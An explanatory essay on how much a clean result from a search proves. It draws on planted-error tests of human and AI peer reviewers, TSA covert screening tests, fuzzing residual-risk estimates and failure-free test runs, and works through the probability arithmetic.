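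Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test on 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. They took three reports of medical trials already published in journals, with the authors' names removed (*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*), and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so their power was about 30%. More than 60% caught the most obvious error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Training helped at first, but the benefit was gone six months later, according to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in scientific publishing.

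If 30% of papers have a major error, a clean report from one such reviewer would lower the probability that a given paper has one only to about 23%, assuming that no paper has more than one. Reviewers also differed widely. The standard deviation on the first paper was 1.9 errors, but it would have been at most 1.4 if all reviewers had been equally good and had found errors independently. An editor who receives a clean report usually doesn't know whether it came from one of the better reviewers.

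Since 2025, several teams have planted errors to test AI reviewers, which are language models that read a paper and list its problems. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. They tested 12 systems, including one they had built. The worst found about 1% of the errors in one of the two fields and the best found 81%. The choice of model made the biggest difference, with three leading models differing by about 50 percentage points when given the same one-sentence request. On the astrophysics papers, the same model with the same tools found 29% of the errors when asked in one sentence to write a referee's report, and 61% when given detailed instructions. Even with the detailed instructions, it never opened the cited papers, although it could have, and it caught only 27% of the planted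 errors about what those papers said. A system that had to retrieve the cited papers caught 47%. A clean result from an AI reviewer therefore means little unless the reader knows which model, instructions and tools produced it.

The share of planted errors a reviewer finds also depends on which errors are planted. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, and the best system found 72% of them. *FLAWS* (2025) used errors serious enough to invalidate a paper's main claims, and the best model found 39%, even though it could name ten suspect passages per paper. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one logical error each, and the best system found 27%. Some of this variation comes from the models, since the best system in the *ProReviewer* test ran on a much smaller one, but it still beat systems running on far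 larger models. The score also depends on who writes the errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and his first set was so easy that the models found almost all of them. He then made the errors harder, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice, and the systems found between 30 and 71.

These scores measure only the miss rate. To estimate false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues also gave each system the unaltered papers. For most systems, judges rejected fewer than 10% of the reported problems as clearly false. This figure is a share of the reported problems, not the false-alarm rate defined earlier, but it suggests that the unaltered papers had genuine problems.

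### Are planted flaws as hard to find as real ones?

All of these estimates depend on reviewers finding planted flaws as often as real ones. Suppose the reviewer who found 17 of 20 planted flaws is as good at finding real flaws of the same kinds, but 30% of real flaws are of a kind that nobody planted and the reviewer never notices. The miss rate for real flaws is then 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 100%, or about 43%. At a base rate of 30%, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is 15%, twice the 7% calculated from the planted flaws alone.

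Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, checked the assumption for software, using eight C programs. One, from the European Space Agency, had 38 real faults on record. The other seven had faults that people had written by hand and tried to make realistic. The researchers generated mutants of all eight programs, drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests for each, and compared the share of mutants that each set caught with the share of faults. They concluded that mutants were about as hard to catch as real faults, and that the handwritten faults were harder to catch than either. This is encouraging for mutation testing, but only one program had real faults.

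Those 38 faults were also ones that somebody had found, during testing or in use. Any collection of known flaws leaves out the flaws that everyone has missed, which matter most when a review finds nothing. SPOT has the same problem. It collects errors from published papers that authors later corrected or retracted, and *Tampered ML* (2026) describes it as a complement to planted errors. Reviewers may find these errors more easily than the ones still undetected in the literature.

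The clearest evidence against the assumption comes from a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds an answer if automatic checks find too much wrong with it. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The checks withheld every answer with one of four kinds of error and 70% to 90% of the rest, for an average of 89%. But they withheld only 44% of the wrong answers that the system had produced by itself, and 36% of the correct ones. Wrong answers therefore got through 56% of the time and correct ones 64%, a likelihood ratio of 0.88, so getting through lowers the probability that an answer is wrong only from 27% to 25%. Using the 89% figure for planted errors would have given 6%. A language model decided which of the system's answers were wrong,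 so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap is large. One likely reason for it is that Venkat and Anjali planted errors that the checks were designed to catch, while the system often went wrong by running a valid query that answered a different question.

AI reviewers may have a similar advantage when a language model writes the planted errors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such errors may be the sort that language models notice, which would make their 72% too high. They checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged only 33 to be definite errors, which would make the 72% too low, because some of the errors a reviewer missed may not have been errors. The detection rate also depends on the mixture of errors. Their best system caught more than 80% of false claims and flaws in experimental design but only 47% of small changes to equations, so its power would be nearer 47% in a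 field where most mistakes are slips in equations. Litvak spread his errors evenly over many categories and admits that nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. Together, the systems he tested caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. If real authors mostly go wrong by leaving things out, the 93% is far too high.

Planted flaws are therefore better for showing that a reviewer is weak than for showing that one is strong. In *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a linter, which is a program that checks documents automatically, found 67 of 68 planted fake citations and broken cross-references. That is an excellent reason to trust it when it reports no broken cross-references, but almost no reason to trust the paper's argument. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors that researchers had planted. Unless real errors in medical papers are much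 easier to spot than those, a clean report from one reviewer is weak evidence that a trial is sound.

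## Covert tests of security screening

Airport security agencies plant flaws during ordinary work. Here a flaw is a prohibited item, and a clean result is a passenger whom the screeners let through. An undercover tester poses as a passenger and tries to get a fake bomb or a disabled gun through a checkpoint. If the screeners don't know which traveller is the tester, the share of testers they stop estimates their search power on a normal day.

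The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs or oversees screening at about 440 US airports. *Aviation Security* (2019) explains how TSA's own covert tests work, based partly on 26 watched by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. TSA officials write a scenario, such as an explosive device in a shoe, that specifies the item, the hiding place and the route. They tell the airport's security director and the local police before testing starts. The tester then queues with everyone else for the document check, the X-ray machine and the metal detector or body scanner. The screeners pass if they recognise the item and keep it out of the departure area. Afterwards the testers go over the result with them, and by law a screener who failed must retrain before doing that job again.

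### Sixty-seven failures in seventy attempts

In June 2015, The Washington Times (2015) and other news organisations reported leaked results showing that screeners had missed fake weapons or explosives in 67 of 70 tests by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department. TSA classifies the results of these tests as secret, and the inspector general, John Roth, gave no number when he testified that November. In *TSA*, his statement to a House committee, Roth (2015) did confirm that the results were "disappointing and troubling". His auditors had run multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes and found consistent results across all of them, with failures of equipment, procedure and human judgement. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), the testers hid inoperable handguns and simulated explosives on their bodies, so the figure covers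 people walking through a checkpoint and not the bags on the X-ray belt.

If the leak was accurate, the screeners' power was 3/70, or about 4%. With the uniform prior used earlier for planted flaws, the expected power is 4/72, or 5.6%, and there is a 95% chance that the true power lies between about 1.6% and 12%. Seventy attempts are therefore enough to show that these checkpoints were very weak against these items, but too few to rank the airports. If the auditors spread their attempts evenly, each airport faced about nine, and a checkpoint that stopped a quarter of testers would still stop none of nine about 7.5% of the time. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that Roth told Congress TSA's own covert tests had shown similar results, which gives the low figure some outside support.

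The inspector general tested the checkpoints again in 2017. The unclassified summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), again reported vulnerabilities in the screeners' performance and in the equipment, but gave no numbers. An unnamed source told ABC News that the failure rate was about 80%, which Good Morning America presented as an improvement on 2015. If the auditors again made 70 attempts, that would be about 14 detections instead of three. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it could reflect easier test items as well as better screening.

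Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, counted eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. One of them, in 2014, found that checked-baggage screening had not improved since 2009, although the government had since spent more than $550 million on it. DHS OIG (2019) told Congress that its tests were still revealing "persistent and troubling problems".

In December 2014 the German newspaper Bild am Sonntag reported that European Commission inspectors had taken weapons or other dangerous items past the screeners at Frankfurt airport in about half of their attempts. The detection rate depends heavily on what the testers carry and where they hide it, so this result doesn't show that Frankfurt's screeners were better than American screeners.

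### Tests that screeners see coming

TSA also has local officials test screeners at their own airports. GAO reports that in 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse against the contractor's testers, and TSA concluded that its pass rates from earlier years had probably been too high. Officials suspected that screeners had often known about the tests. At seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise, and one smaller airport relied on new employees, the National Guard and FBI staff.

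TSA responded by sending teams from headquarters to run some of the same scenarios. GAO compared the two sets of results, using almost 16,000 tests from October 2016 to March 2018. In each of three six-month periods, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than the local teams did, by more than TSA's limit. For checked baggage, the results agreed closely enough, perhaps because checked-bag screeners never see the tester.

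GAO's staff found that screeners could sometimes tell when they were being tested. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint while they were going on, as he normally did. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because the local team used the same bag every time. Some of the gap may also come from differences between the test bags, because about 80 local teams bought some of the materials and assembled the bags themselves, and some bags would have been harder to catch than others. TSA still used the higher, local figures in its quarterly reports to the White House budget office.

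Covert tests can make screening look much better than it is if screeners are warned of them. Suppose screeners catch 90% of test items when they know a test is on and 40% otherwise, and that they are warned before half of the tests. The testers will measure a miss rate of 35%, but the miss rate on an ordinary day is 60%.

TSA's Office of Inspection, which runs a separate set of tests, tries harder to keep them secret. It tells the airport's security director only just before testing starts, tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after one round, because news of a test spreads quickly between checkpoints. It also discards the result if the screener has faced the same item before.

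Announced tests are still useful because they show what screeners can do when they are paying full attention. Screeners who miss an item in an announced test may need better equipment or training. If they find it in an announced test but miss it in a secret one, the problem is more likely vigilance. TSA's annual proficiency review is an announced test, with X-ray images on a computer and practical exercises in a realistic but inactive lane. In 2015 TSA began to allow up to two practice runs before the graded attempt at those exercises. Officials credited changes like this one for a rise in pass rates that year, so the rise is not evidence that screeners were catching more at the checkpoint.

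### Rare targets

Even a screener who is trying hard may miss things because they seldom appear. In an experiment that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers looked for a tool among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. This pattern is called the low-prevalence effect.

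The calculations so far have assumed that search power doesn't depend on the base rate, but Wolfe's result suggests that a low base rate can reduce it. With no false alarms and a base rate of 1%, a miss rate of 7% would leave a 0.07% chance that a target is present after a clean result. At the volunteers' actual miss rate of 30%, the chance is 0.3%, about four times as high. Someone who measured the miss rate in a test where half of the items had a target would therefore be too confident in the same people's searches for rare targets.

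Psychologists disagreed at first about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested in 2007 that volunteers who repeatedly press the "nothing here" key start pressing it out of habit and notice their mistakes too late. When volunteers could correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group then used images that looked more like X-rays of luggage, and found that the effect persisted even when people could make corrections. They concluded that people see rare targets just as well but demand stronger evidence before reporting them, so they miss more targets and also raise fewer false alarms. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback temporarily restored their performance. In a later study, Wolfe and colleagues found the effect in newly trained airport screeners too.

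The effect gives another reason to keep tests secret. A screener who hears that testers are in the building expects a target, so the conditions are closer to those that produced a 7% miss rate in Wolfe's experiment than to those that produced 30%. The *BMJ*'s test papers raise a similar worry because each contained 14 planted errors, although reading a scientific paper is different enough from scanning a picture that the numbers may not carry over.

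### Threat image projection

Covert tests with real people are expensive, and each screener faces few of them. X-ray machines can test screeners much more often. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener is supposed to flag it. The machine then reveals that the object was fake. TSA uses the system to measure how well screeners recognise prohibited items and to keep them alert. It may also counteract some of the low-prevalence effect by making targets less rare. Airport directors check the scores every month and send anyone below a secret threshold for more training.

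The score measures how often a screener spots the pictures in the software's library while working on real bags. That is narrower than the power of the checkpoint. The inspector general's testers in 2015 carried their items on their bodies, so screeners at those airports could have spotted every projected image and still missed every tester. The score also depends on TSA's choice of pictures. According to GAO, TSA may replace pictures that nearly everyone spots with harder ones, and may reassess often-missed pictures in case they are unrealistically difficult. A rise in the average score might therefore only mean that the library had become easier. A real attacker can also choose the bag and pack things around the bomb, which the software cannot do.

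For years TSA couldn't collect all the scores. The software didn't work with some new X-ray machines, so officials switched it off on those machines for long periods, and in 2013 nearly 14% of airports submitted no results. According to GAO, TSA analysed several months of data and concluded in 2017 that the system was good at keeping screeners vigilant but was little help in deciding how to train them.

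### Test items and real attackers

After the 2015 leak, homeland security officials implied that the testers had special training in beating security. Roth replied that they were ordinary auditors with no such training. If he was right, the 4% detection rate applies to amateurs, and a well-prepared attacker might have been caught less often. Testers have some advantages over attackers, who must obtain real explosives without alerting the police and may be visibly nervous. It is unclear how much this nervousness helps screeners. Customs and immigration officers stopped two terrorists between 1999 and 2001 because of their behaviour, one with explosives in his car. But TSA spent about 878 million dollars on officers trained to spot suspicious behaviour, and GAO concluded from more than 400 studies that the signs they looked for might not identify dangerous passengers.

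Checkpoint tests also leave out everything else that might stop an attack. Richard Reid boarded a flight to Miami with explosives in his shoes, and passengers and crew overpowered him. In 2006, intelligence agencies uncovered a plot to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives, but Roth points out that 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 2001 were unknown to them.

A detection rate applies only to the scenarios that testers tried. In 2016, TSA's threat assessment listed 20 kinds of attack through the express lanes for passengers the agency considers low-risk. Only one of the 30 scenarios that its Security Operations office chose for the following year used those lanes, because officials relied mostly on their own judgement about which procedures screeners neglect. The Office of Inspection used intelligence about current threats and tested more systematically. For one scenario with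 bombs in carry-on bags, it ran 280 tests at larger airports, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about six percentage points.

Keeping the rates secret is reasonable, since a published list of what gets through would help attackers, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge a clean result and can stop the agency from learning. The most recent round of tests is an extreme case. In 2025 TSA began letting passengers keep their shoes on, and the inspector general's staff, who then tested checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives, questioned whether the scanners could detect threats in footwear. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, published in March 2026, the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA's leaders. Almost five months after the audit came out, TSA had not given its formal response, which was due within 90 days. In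 September 2026 CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* quoted Brian Sullivan, a former federal aviation agent, who said that the equipment couldn't reliably identify explosives in shoes but gave no detection rate.

Even when TSA's leaders know the results, they have been slow to act on them. Starting in 2015, the Office of Inspection submitted nine vulnerabilities found in its tests to a new process for fixing them. GAO found that the process had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. The department later added deadlines. Testers were also supposed to record whether screeners had failed because they lacked knowledge, lacked skill or did not take the procedure seriously. In most of the failures that GAO's staff watched, the testers picked the same cause, and they said they chose it by default after ruling out the other two.

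### A day without a find

Screeners often find guns that people have forgotten in their bags, so this example is about bombs. It assumes that one passenger in 100 million carries one, which is almost certainly too high. With the 1.8 million passengers a day that Roth mentions, someone would try to take a bomb through security about once every eight weeks. The table compares a 95% miss rate, close to the 2015 figure, with a 5% miss rate, assuming that screeners check every alarm and that passengers act independently. The last row uses the 708 million passengers that TSA screened in 2015, according to GAO.

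| | Miss rate 95% | Miss rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a passenger has a bomb, before screening | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| The same, after screeners let the passenger through | 1 in 105 million | 1 in 2 billion |
| Chance that anyone brings a bomb on a given day | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| The same, after a day without a find | 1.7% | 0.09% |
| Chance of a whole year without a find | 70% | 0.1% |

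A passenger who gets through is almost certainly harmless at either miss rate, but with the weak screeners nearly all of that confidence comes from how few passengers are dangerous to begin with. A day without a find should hardly change a reviewer's beliefs. Even if seven people had tried in a year, the weak screeners would probably have missed them all, so a year without a find would be unsurprising.

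The better reason to think bombers are rarer than this is that aircraft don't blow up several times a year. At a miss rate of 95%, between six and seven bombs would get on board every year. When TSA's administrator, David Cummins, told CBS's Boston station in 2026 that "we have kept the skies safe", he was citing this kind of evidence. It shows that few bombers succeed, but not how many the screeners would stop. The screeners may also deter some people who would otherwise try.

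If one passenger in 10 billion carried a bomb, a bomb would reach an American checkpoint about once every 14 years. Perfect screeners would have a 49% chance of finding no bombs in a decade, and screeners who missed 95% of bombs would have a 97% chance. A decade without a find would therefore only roughly double the odds that the screeners were the bad ones rather than the perfect ones. An undercover tester with a fake bomb can provide stronger evidence in one morning.

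## How the value of extra searching declines

A reviewer who has found nothing in a program can usually keep looking. Suppose that a week's search misses 20% of flaws. If all flaws are equally easy to find, a second week will miss 20% of those, leaving 4%, so doubling the effort squares the miss rate. If some flaws are harder to find than others, those left after the first week are mostly hard ones, so the second week catches a smaller share of them and more than 4% remain.

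### Why the hard flaws survive

Suppose that half of all flaws are easy and a week's search finds 95% of them, while the other half are hard and the same search finds 5%. One week misses 50% of flaws overall. Two weeks miss 0.25% of the easy ones and 90.25% of the hard ones, or about 45% overall, although squaring 50% would have given 25%. The general rule is:

miss rate of a doubled search = (miss rate of the single search)² + variance of the miss rate across flaws

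The variance measures how much the miss rate differs from one flaw to another. Here it is 0.2025, which accounts for the whole gap between 25% and 45%.

Real flaws have many grades of difficulty, so a more realistic model gives each flaw its own discovery rate, λ. A flaw with rate λ survives T units of effort with probability e^(−λT), the same exponential that search theorists use at sea. Statisticians often assume that such rates follow a gamma distribution, mainly because it makes the algebra easy. It has two parameters, a and b. The average rate is a/b, and a smaller a makes the rates more unequal, with many close to zero and a few very high. The probability density of a rate λ is:

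b^a × λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) / Γ(a)

Γ(a) is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. To find the share of flaws that survive, multiply this density by e^(−λT) and integrate over all rates. The multiplication only turns e^(−bλ) into e^(−(b+T)λ), so the integral has the same form as before with b + T in place of b, and the Γ(a) cancels. This leaves:

share of flaws that survive = (b / (b + T))^a

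The table uses a = 0.5 and b = 1, and compares this with the case where every flaw has the average rate of 0.5. The last two columns give the probability that a program has a flaw after a clean result, assuming it has at most one flaw and the base rate is 30%.

| Effort | Survive, equal rates | Survive, unequal rates | Flaw after clean result, equal rates | Flaw after clean result, unequal rates |
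|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 71% | 21% | 23% |
| 3 | 22% | 50% | 8.7% | 18% |
| 8 | 1.8% | 33% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| 24 | 0.0006% | 20% | 0.0003% | 7.9% |
| 99 | practically none | 10% | practically zero | 4.1% |

After one unit of effort, the results look much the same whether flaws are found at equal or unequal rates. After 99 units, a tenth of the flaws remain if the rates are unequal, and halving that to 5% would take another 300 units.

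The rates of the surviving flaws also follow a gamma distribution, with an average of a/(b + T). After 99 units of searching, the average has fallen from 0.5 to 0.005, so the next unit would find only about one in 200 of the survivors. The likelihood ratio of a clean result rises from 0.71 for the first unit to 0.995 for the hundredth. A reviewer who has searched a program for 99 units therefore learns almost nothing from one more clean unit, or from another year without a reported flaw in software that people have attacked for decades.

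The model's weak point is that survival late in a search depends on how many flaws have rates close to zero, and the early results provide little evidence about that. If the method can never find 5% of flaws, survival will level off at 5%, but nobody could tell this from the first few units.

### How unequal are flaws?

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of the defects that customers had encountered in the company's large software products. He assumed that each defect caused problems at random, at its own average rate, and estimated the distribution of those rates. About a third of the defects would each cause a problem on a single machine only about once in 5,000 years of running. IBM learned of them because many customers ran the same code. A tester who ran the software for ten machine-years would have had a 0.2% chance of encountering any given one of these defects, and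 1,000 machine-years would have raised the chance to only 18%.

Adams studied whether customers should install fixes before a defect caused them trouble. He found that most of the benefit came from removing a small number of defects that caused frequent failures, which turned up early in the product's life. Once the code had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer was better off waiting for a problem before installing a fix, because fixes can introduce new errors.

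*Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper about finding and removing the causes of failure, describes a similar pattern. Testing has diminishing returns because causes with low failure rates tend to show up later. In most of the data, a brief period of frequent failures is followed by a long period with a low, constant failure rate.

More recent evidence comes from fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of randomly generated or altered inputs to another program and watches for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, for more than four years of processor time in total. They measured how the number of vulnerabilities found and the amount of each program's code reached changed with the number of machines. They simulated the additional machines by dividing the time of each discovery by the number of machines.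 This ignores the overhead of synchronizing the machines, so the real returns would be worse.

Twenty-five of the programs contained known vulnerabilities, and 512 machines would have taken under a minute to find the ones that one machine found in 5 hours 40 minutes. But each additional vulnerability required multiplying the number of machines by roughly the same factor. A straight line relating the number of vulnerabilities found to the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97% to 99% of the variation. This evidence is thin because there were so few known vulnerabilities, but code coverage, for which there was far more data, mostly showed the same diminishing returns or worse.

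Böhme and Falk attribute the pattern to differences in how hard flaws are to find. As the number of machines grows, the chance of finding any particular flaw stays near zero for a long time, then climbs quickly to near one. In a simulation, they gave 1,000 flaws different chances of being found in the original run, from near certainty down to about one in four billion. As many flaws had chances between one in two and one in four as between one in four and one in eight, and so on. Each doubling of the machines then made about the same number of additional flaws likely to be found. If real flaws were spread like this, each doubling would lower the miss rate by only about three percentage points, and a thousandfold increase would lower it by about 30.

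Böhme and Falk imagine that Google runs its fuzzers on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs that 25,000 machines had missed, and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzers and 250 million machines would then find at most about five more in a month. For an attacker with 5 million machines, twice Google's number, they put the chance of finding one at 15% or less, which seems too low. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so if it yields five bugs, one doubling yields 0.75 on average, and the attacker could have roughly an even chance of finding at least one.

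The law fails if all flaws are equally easy to find, or if only one is left. When only one is left, each doubling of the machines nearly doubles the chance of finding it, until the chance reaches about 63%. This doesn't help much after a clean result, because the reviewer doesn't know the discovery rate of the one flaw that may remain and has to average over all the rates it might have.

Security researchers who discussed these results with Böhme and Falk on Twitter raised a better objection, that the difficulty of finding a flaw isn't fixed. Cornelius Aschermann pointed out that a fuzzer that knows the grammar of its inputs reaches more code with a fraction of the computing power, and that better techniques can reduce the computing power needed by orders of magnitude. A discovery rate therefore depends on both the flaw and the search method. After a long search that finds nothing, a tester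 will often learn more from a different method than from ten times as much searching with the old one.

Repeated searches can also waste effort by finding the same flaws again. Shape of Code (2023), a blog by the software researcher Derek Jones, describes data from eight fuzzers run on a program called JasPer. Most ran more than 1,500 times each, and together the eight found 77 distinct coding mistakes. Nobody fixed the mistakes between runs, so the fuzzers kept hitting the same ones, and many fuzzers stop at the first crash.

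### Behaviours seen only once

A tester whose fuzzing run has found no crash doesn't know a or b, and so can't use the gamma formula. There is a way to estimate how much is left to discover from the run itself. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German Enigma cipher. Good published it in 1953, and Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, quotes his version, which concerns the chance that the next animal sampled will belong to a new species:

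chance that the next observation is new ≈ number of species seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose a fuzzer has tried 10,000 inputs, and 20 of them each took a path through the program that no other input took. If one of the 10,000 inputs is picked at random, the chance that its path is missing from the other 9,999 is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. The next input will be compared with 10,000 earlier inputs instead of 9,999, which makes little difference, so its chance of taking a new path is also about 0.2%.

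Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (software testing as species discovery, 2018) uses the estimated chance that the next input does something new as an upper limit on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input will expose a flaw when none has so far. The limit holds because an input that crashes the program for the first time does something new. In Böhme's example, twelve hours into a run, each input has a seven in a million chance of finding a new path, and the fuzzer discovers one every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the tester can expect to wait 15 minutes for a new path. The tester can stop once the chance of something new falls below a level that seems acceptable.

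The probability that a flaw exists can remain high even when the residual risk is low. Suppose a program has a 30% chance of having a flaw that one input in a billion would trigger. A fuzzer tries 10 million inputs without a crash, and five paths occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate correctly puts the residual risk at no more than one in two million. But the run had only a 1% chance of finding the flaw, so the probability that it exists falls only to 29.8%. If it does exist, an attacker who tried several billion inputs would probably find it.

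The number of crash-free inputs also bounds the crash rate, usually more tightly than the Good–Turing estimate does. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue, since it shows whether the current method is still reaching anything new.

### Where the Good–Turing estimate goes wrong

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that the estimate is often far too high. Testers usually count pieces of code, not whole paths, and one input runs many pieces. If the first input runs 23 pieces, all of them have occurred once, and the estimate is 23/1, which can't be a probability. A rare input can also reach a long stretch of new code. In one of their examples, the hundredth input reaches a branch about 1,000 pieces long, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although the program has hardly changed.

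Their remedy is to count the inputs that ran at least one piece of code that no other input ran, and divide by the total number of inputs. In the example, this moves the estimate only from 0.02 to 0.03. They adapted it from a method for classical Chinese poems, in which certain characters tend to appear together. To test both estimates, they fuzzed eight widely used programs for 24 hours and then kept going to see how often something new turned up. For seven of the eight programs, the Good–Turing estimate was off by more than the true probability, and the new estimate's median error was a fifth as large. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to one in a thousand after about six minutes. The new estimate reached that level after seven minutes and the Good–Turing estimate after almost six hours.

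These errors are on the cautious side and waste only computing time. The estimates are much further from the risk that testers care about. Lee and Böhme also fuzzed four programs with known bugs and compared the estimates with how often inputs exposed a new bug. The average error of the Good–Turing estimate was 124 to 3,557 times the true risk, depending on the program, and that of the new estimate was 38 to 348 times. Inputs reach new code much more often than they expose new bugs, so the chance of reaching new code is a very loose upper limit on the chance of exposing a new bug.

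Errors in the other direction are more dangerous, and they arise with the most commonly used fuzzers. The formula assumes that every input comes from the same random process. A greybox fuzzer saves any input that reaches new code and makes later inputs by altering the saved ones, so the process changes. A flaw behind two unlikely steps may be almost out of reach until the fuzzer takes the first step, and then become easy to find. Böhme and Falk saw something like this when they fuzzed the library libxml2 for three months and the amount of newly reached code suddenly began to grow faster. In a 2021 ESEC/FSE conference paper, Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz called the problem adaptive bias and warned that it makes the usual estimates too low, so an engineer may stop far too early.

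They proposed corrections, which Lee and Böhme later tested on the same eight programs. One correction, which uses only the inputs since the fuzzer last saved one, was at least 100 times too low on every program and typically about 2,600 times too low. Another, which makes a separate estimate for each saved input and combines them, was typically about 70 times too high, or about 33 times too high with Lee and Böhme's own remedy applied. The estimates that err upwards are safer for a tester to use, but they are still inaccurate. Forecasting how fast a greybox fuzzer will reach new code seems easier. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues corrected for the changing process in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, which made the error of such forecasts at least ten times smaller on four of five programs.

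The estimate leaves out some flaws. A fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out in *Reachable Coverage* (2023), and there is no general way to work out which code that is. The estimate can fall almost to zero while whole components remain untested.

A flaw can also be in code that the fuzzer has run millions of times. A message that exploited Heartbleed ran the same lines of OpenSSL as a legitimate one, usually without a crash, so a tester who tracked which code had run would have seen nothing new.

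## Long runs of tests without a failure

Engineers often need a system only to fail rarely. A long run of tests without a failure can support the claim that it does, even if the run is weak evidence that the system has no flaws. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, must act when the reactor gets into a dangerous state. Its software-based part had a target of at most one failure in 1,000 such demands, and its hardwired backup had a target of one in 10,000, according to Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Testers can simulate thousands of demands, so they can hope to check targets like these directly.

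### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability x, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − x)^n. To find an upper bound on x, take the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − x)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − x) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

x ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − x) is very close to −x when x is small. Statisticians call the resulting 95% upper bound on the failure rate, about 3/n after n clean tests, the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one in 1,000, which was the target for Sizewell B's software. A 99% bound uses 4.6 instead of 3, so the backup's target of one in 10,000 would take about 46,000 clean tests. The same arithmetic applies to safety prompts that an AI model handles without a failure.

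John D. Cook, who writes a blog on statistics, points out that a run of tests without a failure gives an unusually precise estimate of the failure rate. If 40% of 10,000 tests fail, the uncertainty about the true rate is on the order of one in 100, but if none fail, it is on the order of one in 10,000. One of his readers adds that a low bound on the rate doesn't show that it is zero, because 1,000 random draws from a box of a million marbles would miss a single black one 99.9% of the time.

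The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of runs of n tests would be clean. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on the prior. Under the uniform prior used earlier for planted flaws, Bayes' rule gives the failure rate a density of (n + 1)(1 − x)^n at x after n clean tests. The probability that the rate is below a bound b is then 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1), which is almost exactly 95% when b is 3/n and n is large. A reviewer with good reason to expect a higher failure rate than the uniform prior implies should be less confident.

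### The rule of succession

The expected failure rate is 1/(n + 2), by the same formula as the expected miss rate for planted flaws, so the chance that the next test succeeds is:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Under the rule of succession, a system that has passed n tests has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of passing the next m. It therefore has about an even chance of passing another n tests, and about a 1% chance of passing another 100n. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied the rule to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

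Costa (2025) explains in *From Hume to Jaynes* why Laplace's calculation can never show that the sun will rise forever. The uniform prior spreads its probability over infinitely many failure rates and gives none to a rate of exactly zero. No amount of evidence can raise that probability, just as none can for a seabed cell that starts with a probability of zero.

### A billion hours

A common requirement for critical equipment in civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That figure is for a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

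If a reviewer starts from a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, then after t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the system's chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). For an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the system must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

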